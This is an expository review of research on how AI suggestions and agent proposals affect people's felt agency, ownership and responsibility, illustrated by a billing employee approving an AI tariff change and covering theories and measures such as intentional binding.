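# How AI suggestions affect people's sense of agency and responsibility

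## What agency and responsibility mean here

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists have studied it mostly with small, quick acts. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) note in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* that participants typically use a keyboard or mouse. Outside the laboratory, people increasingly act on suggestions from software, which may finish a sentence, rank some options, or work out a whole step for a person to approve.

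Suppose an employee in an electricity supplier's billing department works with an AI agent, which is software that combines an AI model with access to other programs so that it can take actions as well as write text. The agent processes a customer's complaint and proposes moving the account to a different tariff. The employee sees a two-line summary with two buttons and clicks "approve", and the agent updates the account. A month later the customer calls. The agent had missed a discount in the old contract, and the change has cost the customer a few hundred pounds.

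"Yes", "no" and "sort of" are all sensible answers to the question of whether the employee did that, because it combines at least six questions. Two are about agency, one is about ownership and three are about responsibility.

### Feeling, judging and owning

The *feeling of agency* arises during an action, without reflection. The *judgement of agency* is a person's considered answer afterwards to "did I cause that?". The distinction comes from the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes the feeling as an automatic registration that needs no concepts, and the judgement as a belief about who initiated the movement. The judgement builds on the feeling but also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms, so the two can disagree. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives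 the example of someone alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. The surprise weakens the feeling of agency, but the person still concludes "it must have been me" because nobody else was there.

In the billing case, the employee's feeling of agency over the click is probably intact, since the button changed colour as expected when they pressed it. But the tariff changed in a database the employee never saw, and the loss surfaced a month later. It's hard to see how an unreflective feeling could extend to those effects, though a judgement can. The same feeling at the moment of the click is compatible with judging "I approved it, so yes" or "the agent did it, I only let it through". This makes it difficult to apply laboratory results to approvals. A common indirect measure of agency, *intentional binding* (the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in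 time than they were), may pick up something real about the click and nothing about the tariff.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites a proposal to split the sense of agency further, into senses of intentionality, initiation and control. The employee initiated the update by clicking, but the goal came from the agent, and the employee had no control over how the update ran after the click.

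People can also feel agency when they cause nothing. Moore gives the example of "placebo buttons". A survey of pedestrian crossings in New York found that most of the buttons did nothing because timers ran the lights. Most people who press such buttons never notice. An "approve" button could work the same way. If the company had set the agent to apply every change after ten minutes, whether or not the employee approved it, the employee's click would have felt the same.

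*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, apply the idea to immaterial objects as well as material ones, and *Psychological ownership* (2015), a review of the research on employees, quotes their definition, which comes down to the sense that a thing is "MINE". Legal title doesn't come into it. People feel that the desk they use at work is theirs although the employer owns it, as *Development of a Japanese version of the Psychological Ownership Scale* points out. (Researchers on bodily experience use "sense of ownership" for something else, the feeling that a hand or a thought is one's own, which Braun, Debener and colleagues (2018) review in *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*. The billing employee has no doubts about whose finger it was.)

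*Exploring the Concept, Antecedents, and Consequences of Environmental Psychological Ownership* lists three routes to psychological ownership named by Pierce and his co-authors: perceived control, personal investment and intimate knowledge. The employee could only say yes or no, spent a few seconds on the decision and had only a two-line summary to go on. On this account, the employee would probably feel little ownership, even if they readily said "yes, I approved that". Conversely, someone who spends a morning reworking a letter that the agent drafted may come to think of it as their own, although most of the words came from the machine.

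### Three kinds of responsibility

*Felt responsibility* is how much a person holds themselves answerable for an outcome. *Assigned responsibility* is how much others, or the law, hold that person answerable. *Causal responsibility* is how much the person's contribution actually determined the outcome.

Assigned responsibility usually starts from the person's role. The company made this employee the one who approves tariff changes, so it will want an explanation from them. Common sense and criminal law also require agency. According to *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, both tie agency to the capacity to choose, at least between acting and refraining, and the capacity to carry out the choice. The employee had both, since they could have clicked "reject" and their click took effect. The same account also requires that the person know what they are doing. This is less clear here,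 because the employee knew that a tariff would change but not that a discount would vanish.

The causal part is harder to pin down than it looks. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, first describe an existing measure for single events. It sets a person's causal responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in what others did, that would make this person's act decisive. Without the click the tariff would have stayed as it was, so N is 0 and the employee scores 1, the maximum. (If a colleague had approved as well, and either approval was enough, N would be 1 and each of them would score a half.)

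Douer and Meyer think that this has limited value for systems that mix people and machines, because it takes one known set of actions and leaves out chance. They propose an average over many cases instead. For the simplest situation, in which a system gives a two-way signal Y and a person then makes a two-way choice X, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, write the person's share as

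Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the person's choices, or how uncertain an observer would be about them in advance, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's output. The score is 1 when the person decides independently of the system and 0 when the system's output completely determines the person's choice.

Suppose the agent recommends a tariff change for half of all complaints and no change for the rest, and the employee follows each kind of recommendation 95 per cent of the time. Then H(X) is 1 bit, H(X|Y) is about 0.29 bits, and the employee's share is about 0.29. The share falls to about 0.08 if the employee follows 99 per cent of recommendations, and to 0 if the employee follows all of them.

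The same click can therefore count as fully decisive or as contributing almost nothing, and both numbers are correct. The first measures the click's effect on this customer's tariff, and the second measures what the employee adds to the system on average over a year of complaints. Because the average counts only the unique human contribution, an employee who checks every contract and always finds the agent right scores 0, the same as one who never looks.

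How responsible people feel need not match any of this. One employee may feel responsible for the customer's money even though the manager has already blamed the software, while another may blame the system even though the audit log lists their name. Douer and Meyer warn that a person may bear full legal responsibility for a bad outcome after contributing very little to it. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position, who take the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car takes the impact in a crash.

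### Five steps of an action

Much of the confusion in the billing case comes from treating "the action" as one thing. It is clearer as five steps: proposing (putting a possible action forward), choosing (settling on one option over others), authorising (giving permission to go ahead), carrying out, and the outcome. A similar engineering scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Douer and Meyer build on, has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and implementing the decision. For approvals, though, "deciding" is too broad, because different parties can choose and authorise.

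A person who acts alone does the first four steps, often without noticing that they are separate. AI systems take over different steps, depending on their design.

| Kind of AI involvement | Proposing | Choosing | Authorising | Carrying out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | System offers the next words | Person, by accepting or typing on | Person, with the same keystroke | System inserts the words | Visible at once and easy to edit |
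| Recommendation | System names or ranks options | Person | Person | Usually the person | Varies |
| Proposal for approval | System | Mostly the system | Person | System | Often later and out of sight |
| Automated action with a human watching | System | System | Nobody at the time; someone gave general permission earlier | System | Person may see it in a log |

The important cell is "mostly the system". The billing employee chose between "approve" and "reject", but not between tariffs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that is about to write up its research. One version asks the user what the report should be like. A more autonomous version picks the format itself and asks the user only to confirm it, so the user still has a say, but only after the agent has chosen.

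Feng and colleagues order the possibilities by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. With completions and recommendations, the user mostly remains an operator, who plans the work and calls on the system for help. An agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five roles to rate the risk of agents inside companies. Real products don't fit these roles neatly. For example, if an approval goes through automatically after ten minutes, the user is closer to an observer than an approver.

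Here, a *suggestion* is any action, text or choice that a system proposes to a person who is free to refuse it. This covers the first three rows of the table but not the fourth, where the action happens before anyone can refuse. A *reviewer* is a person assigned to approve or reject what an AI system proposes.

### Cues, resistance and going along

Some of the relevant evidence predates AI suggestions and uses much simpler influences. A *prime* is a word, picture or sound that comes before an action and brings a thought to mind. It is a *hidden cue* (subliminal) if it appears too briefly for the person to notice, and a *visible cue* (supraliminal) if the person consciously perceives it. A *compatible cue* names or points to the action the person then performs.

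By these definitions, the box on the employee's screen looks like a visible cue, and a compatible one once the employee clicks "approve". But unlike a prime, it gives a reason, comes from a source the employee may or may not trust, and requires a response. Only evidence can show whether findings about primes also apply to a cue with these features.

Two other terms describe how people respond to suggestions. *Reactance* is the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, often by doing the opposite of what someone urged. For example, an employee might reject a sound proposal because the software keeps prompting them to accept it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk even at the first level of agent autonomy. Reactance leads people to reject suggestions and automation bias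 leads people to accept them, regardless of whether the suggestions are good, so either can lead to a wrong decision.

### Why the feeling matters, and what it can't do

Feeling responsible matters partly for social reasons. Moore, drawing on earlier work, treats responsibility as one of the main social functions of the sense of agency, because people who answer for what they do can learn from praise and punishment, and groups can rely on them. If approving a machine's proposals weakens this feeling, the billing employee may be slower to admit to the lost discount or correct it. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, argue that people who see an AI system as an agent tend to transfer responsibility to it and shift blame away from themselves.

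Organisations have a person approve AI suggestions partly in the hope that someone who has to answer for the result will check it first. But feeling responsible and checking effectively can easily occur without each other. The employee might have felt fully responsible for the decision, read the summary three times and still clicked "approve", because the summary didn't mention the discount and the contract was in another system. A bored colleague who felt little responsibility, but had a checklist that included "open the old contract", would have caught the error.

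Checking well takes information, time, and enough skill to recognise a wrong proposal. Douer and Meyer point out that putting a person in the loop doesn't ensure that they contribute meaningfully, particularly when the system's abilities far exceed theirs. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role, and add that a disengaged user may approve things by accident. A company could make its reviewers feel more responsible, for instance by having them type their full name under each approval. To find out whether they also check better, it would have to slip some wrong proposals into the queue and count how many they reject.

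## What the theories predict about outside suggestions

Psychologists have four main accounts of where the sense of agency comes from. These accounts were developed around key presses, joysticks and pointers on a screen, but each specifies what information people use to judge whether an act was their own. Each therefore leads to a prediction about the billing employee, and these predictions differ.

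### Comparing the result with a prediction

The comparator model began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a light switch. When someone wants the light on, their brain works out a command for the hand and sends it to the muscles. It also sends a copy to a *forward model*, which predicts what the person will see and feel. When the light comes on, the brain compares it with the prediction. The person feels a sense of agency if the two match, and a weaker one if they don't.

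According to Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, it follows that the sense of agency should shrink as the mismatch grows, and that it can arise only after the feedback has come in. The first prediction has a lot of support. For example, when people moved a joystick and saw a virtual hand move at a different angle, they were more likely to attribute the movement to someone else.

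The comparator model predicts that a suggestion affects the sense of agency only if it makes the result less predictable, because nothing in the loop records where the goal came from. Whether the employee thought of the new tariff or read it in a box, the brain sends the finger the same command and the button changes colour as predicted. An inline completion that inserts exactly the grey words on the screen would match the prediction, but one that also reformats the paragraph would not.

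The model is much less informative about the tariff itself. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* notes that researchers dispute whether predictions from motor commands extend beyond the body at all.

Schreiner and colleagues would drop the forward model altogether. In their simpler "ideomotor" account, the brain compares the result directly with the goal. They ran two experiments, each with sixteen people, who flicked a pen towards a target on a screen while a cover hid their arm and the cursor was invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, except that the experimenters sometimes swapped the colours for hits and near misses. People's ratings of their own control followed the colour and hardly depended on where the pen had gone. (People may simply have claimed the successes and disowned the failures. Schreiner and colleagues accept that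 their design can't rule this out.)

If this account is right, a machine could do most of the work and the person would still feel agency, as long as the result was the one they wanted. The employee's sense of agency would be high while the screen read "complaint resolved" and would drop when the customer called about the discount. Its proponents also cite a finding that fits the account, which is that people accept responsibility for typos someone else inserted without their knowledge.

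### Ease of choosing

Chambon and colleagues argue that part of the sense of agency arises earlier, while a person is still choosing what to do. People feel more control over what follows when one action comes readily than when two actions compete. The researchers call this ease of choosing *selection fluency*, and their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which hidden arrows helped or hindered a key press.

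Ease may feel like control because people who know straight away what to do usually get what they want, so they learn to treat ease as an early sign of success. That sign can mislead them, as it did when the hidden arrows changed how much control people felt without changing how much they had.

A suggestion that agrees with what the employee was already leaning towards makes the choice easier, so it should raise their sense of agency, while one that clashes should lower it, whatever the employee then does. An employee who reads the proposal, disagrees and rejects it has had to choose against a competing option, and should therefore feel less in control than a colleague who approves every proposal, even though the first employee contributed more.

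The theory may not carry over so neatly. Chambon and colleagues think people mistake the ease of choosing for control over the action. People have no other explanation for the ease when an arrow is hidden, but a box marked "recommended" gives them one. Orders are also hard to explain by ease alone. An order leaves nothing to select, so people should feel strong agency when they obey. Yet *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews experiments in which people felt less agency under orders, and less when they had fewer options.

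It is also unclear who relies most on ease for their sense of agency. Chambon and colleagues offer two possibilities. People may rely on it more as they gain expertise, like a tennis player who senses where the ball will land while hitting it. Or they may rely on it in unfamiliar situations, before they have learned which actions lead to which outcomes. Veteran reviewers would be the most susceptible to a well-matched suggestion if the first is right, and reviewers in their first week would be if the second is right.

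### A thought that looks like the cause

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that the experience of willing an act is an inference, which can be wrong. People notice a thought and then an act, and infer that the thought caused the act. Wegner and Wheatley give the example of someone in a park on a windless day who thinks that a particular branch is about to move, and then it does. If this kept happening, the person would come to feel that they were moving the branch. They argue that people are in the same position when they move their own arms and legs.

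The inference has three conditions. *Priority* means that the thought comes before the act, and not too long before. Wegner and Wheatley put the outer limit somewhere between three seconds, roughly how long a mind stays on one thing, and thirty, roughly how long short-term memory holds something without rehearsal. *Consistency* means that the thought fits the act. *Exclusivity* means that no other cause is in view. (If the person in the park notices a lumberjack at the foot of the tree, the illusion ends.)

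A thought that comes from outside the person can meet the first two conditions. In Wegner and Wheatley's "I Spy" study, the thought came from a word in the participant's headphones. A proposal on a screen also meets both conditions, since it names the act and usually appears seconds before the click. A proposal that the employee read at nine and approved after lunch would meet them less well, unless they read it again.

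The exclusivity principle predicts that an outside suggestion will weaken a person's sense of agency, because the suggester is another possible cause of the action. Wegner and Wheatley describe an experiment by Wegner and Fuller in which students answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys on behalf of a partner, whose fingers rested on theirs. The students believed that the partner could hear the questions and that they were reading the partner's tiny muscle movements, but the partner heard nothing. The students answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly and attributed 37 per cent of the influence to the partner. Since they gave this much credit to someone who contributed nothing, people seem likely to give substantial credit to an AI agent that really did propose the tariff change.

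Still, Wegner and Wheatley note that people often follow instructions without losing the sense of having acted. Under hypnosis they do lose it. The suggested explanation is that a hypnotist makes a string of easy requests, such as closing one's eyes, and after complying with enough of them, the person may come to see the hypnotist's words as the real cause of their actions and their own thoughts as mere effects of those words. People already tend to give more credit to earlier events in a causal chain, and repetition may strengthen that tendency. By this reasoning, someone working through an approval queue should lose little sense of agency from a single suggestion, but rather more from the two-hundredth of the day. This prediction stretches an already speculative explanation, but it would be easy to test by asking reviewers to rate their sense of agency at different points in the queue.

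The theory also makes a different prediction from selection fluency about rejections. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people may feel a particular surge of will when they override a strong impulse. An employee who overrides a recommendation is in a similar position, because their own thought can explain the rejection but the recommendation can't.

Synofzik and colleagues object that this kind of inference happens too late to distinguish the effects of a person's movement from other events while the person is moving. It also seems to require concepts, yet crickets, which presumably lack them, can tell their own sounds from others. They conclude that the theory describes the judgement of agency but does not explain the feeling of agency. This gap matters less for approvals, because most questions about the billing employee concern the judgement.

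### Why a good suggestion pulls both ways

If the agent proposes a tariff that the employee was already considering, the choice becomes easier, and a thought that matches the action comes just before the click. Selection fluency, priority and consistency therefore all predict that the employee will feel more agency. Exclusivity predicts less, because the employee can see that the agent suggested the tariff.

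Designers can't avoid this by improving the suggestions. An employee could see a suggestion, rather than their own thought, as the cause of an act only if the suggestion matches the act. A matching suggestion makes the choice easier, but it also gives the act a second possible cause.

Hiding the source would remove the conflict. Magicians do this when they "force" a card, steering a spectator to it while the spectator feels free. The theoretical paper *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) uses this trick to distinguish agency over the decision, the action and the outcome. Someone told to pick up an object may feel full agency over the action and the outcome, but little over the decision. The spectator feels agency over the decision too, because the influence is hidden. Software that only puts one option at the top of a list is more like the magician than like an agent that announces a proposal.

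Toida's distinction partly resolves the conflict, because the employee could sincerely say both "I did that" and "it wasn't my idea" without contradiction. The conflict returns when someone asks how much of the whole thing was the employee's doing, because the answer has to combine the two.

### Averaging the signals

Moore recounts that researchers used to treat the comparator model and apparent mental causation as rivals, one about signals inside the motor system and the other about cues outside it. *Cue integration* combines them. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, take the idea from research on perception. People who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely mostly on sight, but rely more on touch when an experimenter degrades the picture. They behave as if they were averaging the two estimates and giving the more reliable one more weight:

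combined estimate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²)

Here sᵢ is what cue i indicates, σᵢ² is its variance (how much it scatters from one occasion to the next), and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The employee rates three versions of the same approval from 0 to 100 on the question "How far was that my doing?"

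| Cue (invented numbers) | Variance | No suggestion | Hidden cue | Visible suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The button responded as expected | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| How easily the choice came | 400 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Knowing that "the AI proposed it" | 400 | absent | absent | 20 |
| **Combined estimate** | | **82** | **88** | **77** |

With two cues, the reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/400, so the weights are 4/5 and 1/5. Without a suggestion, the estimate is 4/5 × 90 + 1/5 × 50 = 82. A hidden cue makes the choice easier and raises the estimate to 88. When the employee knows about the proposal, the weights become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the estimate falls to 77, below the 82 without a suggestion.

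The fall isn't inevitable. If the AI's label is so faint that the third cue has a variance of 1,600, the visible suggestion gives about 85, a net gain over no suggestion. Under cue integration, which side of the conflict wins therefore depends on how reliable each signal is.

It also predicts that knowing about the AI will matter more for the tariff than for the click. The employee never sees the tariff change, so the first cue is a poor guide to it. If that cue's variance is 900 instead of 100, the same knowledge lowers the estimate from 83 to 57. Moore and Fletcher report a similar laboratory result, in which primes had a stronger influence when the person's movement was involuntary.

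The fuller, Bayesian version adds what the person believed beforehand:

p(I did it | cues) ∝ p(cues | I did it) × p(I did it)

An employee who arrives at work thinking "the system decides, I just click" starts from a low value of the last term, and a firm enough belief can outweigh the cues. Later information can outweigh them too. In experiments on "choice blindness", people accept and then justify a choice they never made, which Moore and Fletcher interpret as an external cue overriding the internal ones. A log entry marked "approved by you" might have a similar effect on an employee's memory of a decision.

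The simple formula treats the cues as independent, and Moore and Fletcher warn that they won't always be. They aren't independent when an AI makes a suggestion, because the same box on the screen both makes the choice easier and shows the person that the AI proposed it.

The theory's mathematics is also better developed than the evidence for it, which Moore and Fletcher call indirect. Chambon and colleagues report that ease of selection mattered more when the outcome was a surprise, and that its influence could shift within a single trial, whereas reliability is a property of many trials. Schreiner and colleagues object that a defender can always keep the motor cue in the theory by saying that its weight happened to be zero. That objection seems right unless experimenters measure the variances separately, because they could otherwise fit any result by choosing the variances after seeing the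 ratings.

### Authority and company

The social accounts start from felt responsibility instead of control over movements. The best known comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* recounts that 65 per cent went all the way to 450 volts in the most famous version. Milgram explained this as an *agentic shift*, in which people under an authority come to see the authority as the source of what they do and hold themselves less responsible for it.

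Psychologists still argue about this explanation. *Participant concerns for the Learner* calls it "increasingly unconvincing". A rival explanation, "engaged followership", is that people obey because they identify with the experimenter and the scientific cause. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* replies that obedience was just as high when experimenters presented the study as a commercial marketing test. There is also a problem with the evidence. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* notes that people who have harmed someone have a good reason to say they were only following orders, whether or not they felt that way.

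The dispute matters for AI because the two explanations predict different feelings of responsibility. Employees who follow an AI system's suggestions because they believe in the company's AI project may feel fully responsible for the results, while those who follow them because the system has authority over them may not.

On Milgram's account, a suggestion should have little effect on people's sense of agency because they are free to refuse it. But if a manager demands a written reason for every rejection, the suggestion becomes close to an order, even though the wording on the screen is the same. Feeling less agency might in turn make people more compliant. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* found that people were more open to persuasion by an authority after experiences of low agency than after experiences of high agency.

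The parallel with Milgram is loose in one respect, because his participants carried out someone else's decision, while the billing employee authorises something that the agent carries out. The employee is therefore partly a subordinate and partly a commander. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied the commander's role and found that people judged themselves the cause of a meaningful final outcome when their instruction was specific, whereas "Approve" is a very unspecific instruction.

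In *diffusion of responsibility*, people feel less responsible when they act in a group than when they act alone, even if no one in the group has authority over them. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* attributes this to a co-actor making it less clear who caused what. *Social Agency as a continuum* links this diffusion to the bystander effect, where people are less likely to help in an emergency if others are there, and to social loafing, where people put less effort into group tasks.

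*Losing Control in Social Situations* suggests that this effect arises while people are still planning what to do, rather than from shifting blame afterwards. In a game where players lost points, another player's presence lowered felt agency by the same amount whether the loss was large or small. If an AI agent counts as such a player, its presence should lower the employee's sense of agency even when everything goes well. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo describe AI as a new kind of "other" in human action, but that leaves open whether people react to it as they do to a person.

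*Causal discounting* is the most general of the social accounts. People give less credit to one possible cause when they know of another, a principle that Wegner and Wheatley take from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Exclusivity is this principle applied to oneself. Discounting is sound when either cause would have been enough, but not when both were necessary, as they were in the billing case. An employee who thinks "the AI proposed it, so it was hardly me" is discounting their own part, which was as necessary as the proposal.

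Observers can hold a person responsible for what an AI does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read a story in which a user told an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had specified both the goal and the method, participants picked the user as the greater cause, although the AI had done the hacking. This finding concerns assigned responsibility, and the story differs from an approval because the idea came from the human rather than the AI.

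### Predictions for four situations

The table compares each situation with acting on one's own idea, assuming that the cue or proposal matches the person's action and that the result is as expected. The last column covers felt responsibility, and the others cover felt agency.

| Situation | Comparator model | Selection fluency | Apparent mental causation | Cue integration | Social accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
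| Hidden cue | No change | Up | Up, if it brings the act to mind, since no rival is visible | Up, but only slightly if motor signals are clear | No change |
| Visible suggestion | No change | Up if it fits the person's leaning, down if it clashes | Pulled both ways: a timely thought, but a visible rival | Up or down, depending on how prominent the source is | Down if the person treats the system as a co-actor |
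| Order | No change | Up, since nothing competes | Little change at first, down with repetition | Down if the person firmly believes that the authority decides | Down (agentic shift) |
| Approved proposal | No change for the click, no clear prediction for the outcome | Up for the click if the proposal looks right | Down, since the system both had the idea and carried it out | Down, more for the outcome than for the click | Down (diffusion and discounting), more so if refusing is costly |

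## How felt agency is measured

Testing these predictions requires measuring the sense of agency, which is hard to do. Moore calls it "phenomenologically thin" because people are only faintly aware of it while they act, whereas they are vividly aware of what they see. Researchers either ask people about it directly or measure something they think accompanies it, usually a small distortion in how people perceive time.

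### Asking people

The direct questions look interchangeable, but the billing employee could honestly give a different answer to each of them.

Most measures of felt agency are ratings of causation or control. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had people press a key to make tones, then asked "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" on a nine-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". This question is about certainty, so the billing employee, who knows that the click triggered the update, could answer "very much" and still feel like a bystander. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused an aircraft to change course. This question is about the size of their part,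 which the employee might think was small even if certain of having played one.

Other scales make people choose between themselves and another agent. Limerick and colleagues contrast all-or-nothing answers ("me" or "not me") with graded measures. A sliding scale from "me" to "the computer" allows degrees, but any credit a person gives the computer reduces their own share, so causal discounting is built into the scale. Two separate scales would let people give full credit to both.

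Wegner and Wheatley used a different rating line in their "I Spy" study. Participants marked a point between having allowed an event to happen and having intended it, and the researchers converted each mark into a percentage. Approving an AI suggestion is hard to place on this line, because someone who clicks "approve" intentionally allows something to happen.

The word "responsible" can mean different things in different responsibility ratings. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, asked people how responsible they had felt for a shape on a screen turning yellow. Nobody would be blamed for that, so the answers were probably about whether they had caused the change. If a researcher asked a billing employee how responsible they felt for a customer's lost money, the answer would also reflect duty and blame. Ownership questionnaires ask people how much they agree with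 statements that something is theirs, and these statements needn't concern a particular event.

Participants can often guess what an experimenter hopes to find, and may adjust their answers to fit. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, warn that ratings of agency may be open to such *demand effects*. Suppose people spend half an hour resolving complaints themselves and half an hour approving an AI agent's proposals, and rate their control after each. Whatever they felt, they could easily guess that the second rating is expected to be lower. Employees whose job is to approve tariff changes face the opposite pressure, because they know they are expected to say they feel responsible.

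Asking people to rate their agency can also change the feeling, because it makes them think about it. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (2021) identifies hindsight bias as another problem. Once people know how an action turned out, they can't easily report how it felt before they knew.

### Timing an action and its effect

Indirect measures don't ask people about agency. One is *sensory attenuation*, people's tendency to hear a tone as quieter when they triggered it themselves. The most widely used is intentional binding, which researchers measure with a clock or by having people estimate an interval.

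The clock method comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some baseline blocks of trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand was when they pressed it. In other baseline blocks, they heard a tone and reported where the hand was when it started. In further blocks, each key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and people reported the time of either the press or the tone.

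On average, people judged a key press to be 6 ms later than it really was when no tone followed and 21 ms later when one did, a shift of 15 ms towards the tone. They judged the tone to be 15 ms later than it really was when it occurred alone but 31 ms earlier when their key press caused it, a shift of 46 ms towards the press. The perceived gap between the two events therefore shrank by 15 + 46 = 61 ms.

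This might happen with any two events in quick succession, so Haggard and colleagues added two controls. In one, a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls movement made the person's hand twitch, and the tone followed. People judged the twitch to be 27 ms earlier than when it occurred alone and the tone 31 ms later, so the perceived gap grew by 58 ms. In the other, a pulse over a different part of the brain made an audible click but no movement, and the perceived gap hardly changed.

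The table gives the same results as gaps, worked out from the average judgements. The true gap was always 250 ms.

| What came before the tone | Gap implied by judgements of each event alone | Gap when the events came together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 259 ms | 198 ms | −61 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 182 ms | 240 ms | +58 ms |
| Click without movement | 233 ms | 232 ms | −1 ms |

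The second row shows why the baseline is necessary. People notice a twitch late, and they placed it 83 ms after it happened even when no tone followed. Going by the baseline judgments, the twitch and the tone should have seemed 182 ms apart, so the 240 ms people reported is a large expansion. Compared only with the actual 250 ms, it would look like weak binding.

In a second experiment, with twelve new people, Haggard and colleagues varied the delay between the key press and the tone. When the delay was always 250 ms, the perceived time of the tone shifted 97 ms towards the key press. The shift was 35 ms at a fixed delay of 450 ms and 11 ms at 650 ms. When the delays came in random order, the shift was 32 ms at the shortest delay, and there was no shift at the longer ones.

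Interval estimation is simpler. People say how long the gap between the action and its effect seemed, as in the study by Berberian and colleagues, or hold down a key for as long as they think it lasted, as in the one by Dewey and Knoblich. This method also needs a baseline, usually people's judgments of the gap between two tones or two lights that they only observe. The clock method, however, separates the shift in the action from the shift in the effect, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (2024) suggests that it is also more reliable.

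Researchers on computer interfaces soon adopted binding as a measure of agency. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) reports a clock experiment in which 19 people caused a beep either by pressing a button or by tapping their own arm, which had a sensor on it. The beep came 250 ms after the action, but the gap seemed like 207 ms after a button press and 141 ms after an arm tap. Coyle concludes that people feel considerably more in control when they use their skin as the input device. This follows only if more binding means more agency, which psychologists disagree about.

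### Intention, causation or neither

The people in the clock experiment intended the key press but not the twitch. They also knew when the key press was coming, and they had good reason to think it caused the tone. Any of these differences could explain the result.

Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, found binding whether a person's intentional action or a mechanical cause produced the effect, and concluded that binding comes from causation. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to make a stricter comparison. People either pressed a virtual key or watched a recording of such a press, matched in position and timing, without acting. Binding was equally large in both cases. In a NeuroBanter blog post also titled *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), one of the researchers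 explains this as a general feature of perception, in which people perceive two sensations as closer together in space and time when they infer that the sensations have a common cause.

*No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared three events that were about equally predictable: a voluntary movement, a movement imposed on the person, and an external signal. Both kinds of movement produced more binding than the signal did, but the voluntary movement produced no more than the imposed one. Binding therefore seems to increase when the body moves, whether or not the person intended the movement.

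Gutzeit and colleagues separated binding from felt responsibility in two experiments. In the first, forty people pressed a key to turn a white shape yellow after a delay of 300 to 700 ms, or just watched a shape appear and turn yellow. In the second, another forty people pressed a key in both conditions, but in the comparison condition the shape they chose had already been changing colour at random. Their key press triggered its last change, though the shape looked as if it would have changed anyway.

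| Condition | Average error in judging the interval | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: pressed a key | −149 ms | 74% |
| Experiment 1: only watched | −79 ms | 11% |
| Experiment 2: pressed a key, clear effect | −131 ms | 79% |
| Experiment 2: pressed a key, effect looked random | −143 ms | 26% |

Binding appeared in the first experiment, as usual. In the second, people felt far more responsible in one condition than in the other, yet they underestimated the interval by about the same amount in both. If this is right, the usual comparison between pressing a key and watching is a poor measure of agency, because it also compares moving with sitting still. The result also counts against Buehner's explanation, since people didn't believe they had caused the random-looking change. Gutzeit and colleagues suspect that people simply group events that belong to the same trial.

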